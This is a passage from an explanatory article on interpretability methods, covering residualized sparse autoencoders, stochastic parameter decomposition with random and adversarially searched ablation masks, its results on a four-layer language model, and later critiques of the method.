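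To reduce the duplication, Poduval and colleagues predicted each selected layer's vector from the previous selected layer with a linear map plus a constant, and trained the SAE only on what the prediction missed. With at least 80 active latents per token, these residualized SAEs brought overinteraction much closer to zero in Pythia. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing several layers together raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualized SAEs, depending on the spacing of the layers, and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs. The loss improved less consistently in Pythia, where ordinary SAEs gave a lower loss when very few latents were active.

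More additive replacements didn't make ablations of individual latents more precise. Poduval and colleagues tested whether removing latents linked to a misleading attribute would make a classifier rely on it less without hurting performance on the real task. They removed latents from all four Pythia layers at once, using SAEs with 160 active latents per token. The residualized SAEs scored −0.124 and the ordinary ones −0.013 (higher is better). Poduval and colleagues suggest that the joint ablations also removed information the classifier needed.

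## Parameter decomposition: requiring every combination of ablations to work

COAR removes random combinations of components that a researcher chose in advance, such as convolutional filters. Parameter decomposition also removes combinations of components, but it learns what the components are. It splits a model's weight matrices into pieces and trains the pieces so that, on any one input, most of them can be removed in any combination without changing the output.

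### Splitting the weights

An SAE splits an activation vector, which changes with every token. A weight matrix is the same for every input, so it needs only one decomposition. Each component is a rank-one matrix, the product uvᵀ of two vectors. When the matrix receives a vector x, the component computes the number v·x and adds u, scaled by that number, to the matrix's output. If Δ is whatever the components leave over, then

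W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

The components' weights add up exactly, and so do their contributions to that one matrix's output. But the model's final output is not a sum over components, because later matrices and nonlinear functions act on the result. Even without nonlinear functions, the effects of ablations in different layers needn't add up, as in the earlier two-layer model with frozen attention.

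A component therefore has no fixed share of a logit to compare with its ablation effect. Parameter decomposition is instead used to find which components can be removed on a given input without changing the model's output.

### Predicting which components matter

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced the version that later work builds on. In its predecessor, every component took as much memory as the whole model, and gradient attribution decided which components mattered. The 2025 method uses rank-one components and decides by ablation. Each training step works as follows:

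1. Run the intact model on an input and record the output.
2. Use small separate networks to predict a causal importance gᵢ, between 0 and 1, for each component i.
3. Draw a random number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for each component, and compute its mask, mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ.
4. Multiply each component by its mask, add the results to form new weight matrices, and run the model with those.
5. Compare the two outputs, then adjust the components and the importance networks.

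The mask always lies between the importance gᵢ and 1. A component with an importance of 1 keeps its full strength, and one with an importance of 0.4 keeps at least 40 percent. A component with an importance of 0 may be fully present, fully absent or anything in between.

The training combines four losses. The first penalizes any difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. The second and third penalize changes in the model's output, one when all matrices are masked at once and the other when they are masked one at a time. The fourth pushes the importances toward zero by penalizing their sum, with each raised to a power p. Without it, the networks could predict an importance of 1 for every component, and masking would never change the output.

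The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) then applied it to GPT-2 small. Removing one or two components lowered the probability of the correct word for a single fact, such as "golf" for Tiger Woods, and had little effect on unrelated examples.

### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Suppose the rest of a model gives a logit of 5, component P adds 2 and component Q subtracts 2.

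| Share of P kept | Share of Q kept | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Removing both components leaves the logit at 5, but removing either one alone changes it by 2. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant components together would accept an importance of zero for both. If every combination has to work, including partial removal, both must have an importance of 1.

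The weaker test would also accept a decomposition unrelated to how the model works. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One further component makes the components add up to the model's weights. Removing the unimportant components leaves only the one built for the current text, so the output is perfect, but the components amount to a lookup table. The stricter test rejects this table because the other texts' components ruin the output whenever the masks leave them partly switched on.

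The criterion still doesn't reveal a dormant backup. In the earlier three-component example, A and B have an importance of 1 and C has an importance of 0, because C writes nothing while A is intact. The masks never remove A on that input, so C never responds. When either of two duplicates is enough to produce the output, the criterion requires at least one of them to have an importance above zero but doesn't determine which.

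### Searching for the most harmful masks

Random masks can miss combinations that do a lot of damage. Suppose 100 components have an importance of zero, and half of them add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged, and random masks typically change it by about 0.3. But removing only the 50 that add to the logit lowers it by 5.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for harmful masks. Gradient ascent adjusts the numbers rᵢ, each kept between 0 and 1, to make the output as different as possible from the intact model's. The search can't remove the part of a component that its predicted importance protects. To save computation, training carries the masks over from one step to the next and updates them three times per step. Evaluation starts with new masks and uses the same ones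 for every text in a batch.

Sharing the masks across texts makes the test less strict. In the example with 100 components, each might contribute only a little noise that normally cancels out. A search that chose separate masks for each text could make the noise add up on a single text and force all 100 components to count as important. Masks that have to work on many texts at once are more likely to expose a systematic flaw.

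Like Steerling's residual, the leftover matrix Δ makes the sum exact however good or bad the components are. But Δ's importance is always zero, so both kinds of mask can remove it, and a separate penalty keeps it small. Training also penalizes components that are important on many tokens, which favors splitting a component that has two unrelated functions.

### Results for a four-layer language model

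The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 components. Only about 10,000 had appreciable importance, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

A component can have a large activation without being important. For example, one component in a query matrix has a large activation on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems". It is usually important only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes earlier, because a query affects attention only if an earlier position has a matching key.

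The table shows the model's loss on new text with Δ removed. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
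| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9% |

The components almost reproduce the original weights, but the few counted as important at each token don't fully reproduce the model's output. The gap is larger under masks found by searching for harmful ones. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant components completely changes the output.

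Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a useful decomposition needn't survive every possible mask, but they say theirs is less robust than they would like. Noise on individual texts doesn't fully explain the failure at 160 steps, because the search had to use the same masks for all 128 texts in the batch. The criterion that defines an unimportant component therefore holds only approximately.

The decomposition did hold up better than transcoders when the test changed. In one comparison, the researchers replaced all four feed-forward layers and measured the rise in loss. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised it by as little as 0.18 when each received those same activations. When each transcoder instead received the errors of earlier ones, the rise was 2.9 to 3.5, so the transcoders had apparently adapted to one particular test. The decomposition raised the loss by 0.32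 to 0.42 in both settings, and also when only one layer was replaced.

The method also didn't produce narrower components when it had more than it needed. With between half and four times as many available, 6,500 to 7,000 remained in use, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

### Following one component

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradient attribution to trace this prediction back through the components. Two components in the first feed-forward layer respond to "princess". A value component in the last attention layer picks up their signal, and output component 281 writes it at the position of "lost". When the researchers removed component 281 from the original model, the most likely next word became "his".

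A second prompt supports the idea that "his" is the default. On "The prince lost", a small group of components is enough to predict "his". Those components are less specific to gender, and running the princess prompt with only them also gives "his". Component 281 therefore seems to carry the information that overrides the default. The experiment confirms the direction of its effect, but the attribution did not predict how far the probability of "her" should fall.

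The researchers also looked for all the components behind "her", using two ways of deciding which ones to keep.

| Components kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Harmful masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, chosen by removing all others together | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150, chosen with random and harmful masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The numbers are probabilities of "her". Six components can produce the word only if nothing else interferes. The other 144 include components that suppress competing predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a small set outperforms the real model. Their larger set also outperforms it, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 compared with the real model's 0.586, probably because both searches rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the model's probabilities.

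*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing the work, argues that results like these cast doubt on most small circuits found by other methods. For "her", the six components are clearly sufficient under the milder tests, so the doubt is about whether they are the whole explanation.

A separate test measured two components together. The prompt was an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", and the model had to close the bracket. The log-odds in the table, log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, were calculated from the published figures.

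| Removed | Probability of the closing bracket | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 | |
| Component in the last feed-forward layer | 0.158 | −1.67 | 1.86 |
| Component in the layer before it | 0.243 | −1.14 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 | 3.22 |

The separate drops in probability add up to 0.69, which is more than the original probability. In log-odds, they add up to 3.19, almost exactly the drop from removing both components together. The apparent interaction comes from measuring the output in probabilities, although other pairs may behave differently.

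### Costs and limits

The new method replaces the small importance networks with a single transformer that reads activations from every layer of the model. Based on its published dimensions, the transformer has about 540 million parameters, roughly 19 times the number of weights it helps to decompose. The decomposition trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model, and each training step requires several runs to update the masks. Applying the method to a new model usually requires retuning about six settings.

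Bushnaq and colleagues note that they have no general measure of how simple a component is. Their graphs show how strongly one component influences another, but not the function that connects them. Different training runs also find different components. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. The researchers suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, in which case some good decompositions may not contain "component 281".

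A comment on the announcement objected that the method relies on components mattering for only a few tokens, whereas the most important circuits may be active much more often. A researcher replied that the method had already found a pair of components for attending to the previous token that are important almost everywhere, but conceded that the method would not easily separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token.

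### Fitting the test or finding the mechanism

Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, writes that if components have the required properties, "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". But training selects components for passing ablation tests, so passing them is weaker evidence than it would be for components found in some other way. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, saying that training directly on removing all unimportant components together would give almost perfect scores without capturing more of the model's computation.

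Their main reply is that harmful masks are much harder to satisfy by accident. They add that every combination of components is a set of weights for the original architecture, whereas a transcoder can compute things the original layer can't. This limits what the decomposition can compute, but many wrong ways of splitting a matrix also stay within the architecture. Random baselines like those researchers have used for SAEs would help show how much the training adds.

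Editing a component provides a more independent test than ablating it. The researchers changed what one component writes so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, which supports their account of that component. However, they describe the example as cherry-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

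The least favorable evidence comes from *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). Cao, Pruinelli and Thai applied the method to one matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own, which ties each weight component to a feature of the activations. In one test, a language model had to identify which of five text examples didn't belong to a component. Guessing would score 0.20. In another, they removed the components with the largest estimated effect on a chosen SAE latent and measured how selectively that latent changed. A score of 1 means the edit was no more selective than removing random components.

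| Model | Odd one out, harmful masks | Odd one out, Cao and colleagues | Selectivity, harmful masks | Selectivity, Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The ablation losses had mixed effects on the method's results and generally made a transcoder-based alternative worse. The comparison favors the newer method in some ways. Its components are built to match features of activations, which is close to what the second test measures. Cao and colleagues also used the same sparsity setting for the older method in all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say this setting usually needs careful tuning. Adjusting it automatically during training didn't change the conclusion.

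These results contradict the announcement's claim that the approach is more or less ready for large models, though they don't show that the components in the four-layer model are wrong. In Gemma and Qwen, the losses meant to guarantee faithful components produced components that a judge couldn't tell apart by their examples. Removing these components affected the chosen latent no more selectively than removing components at random.
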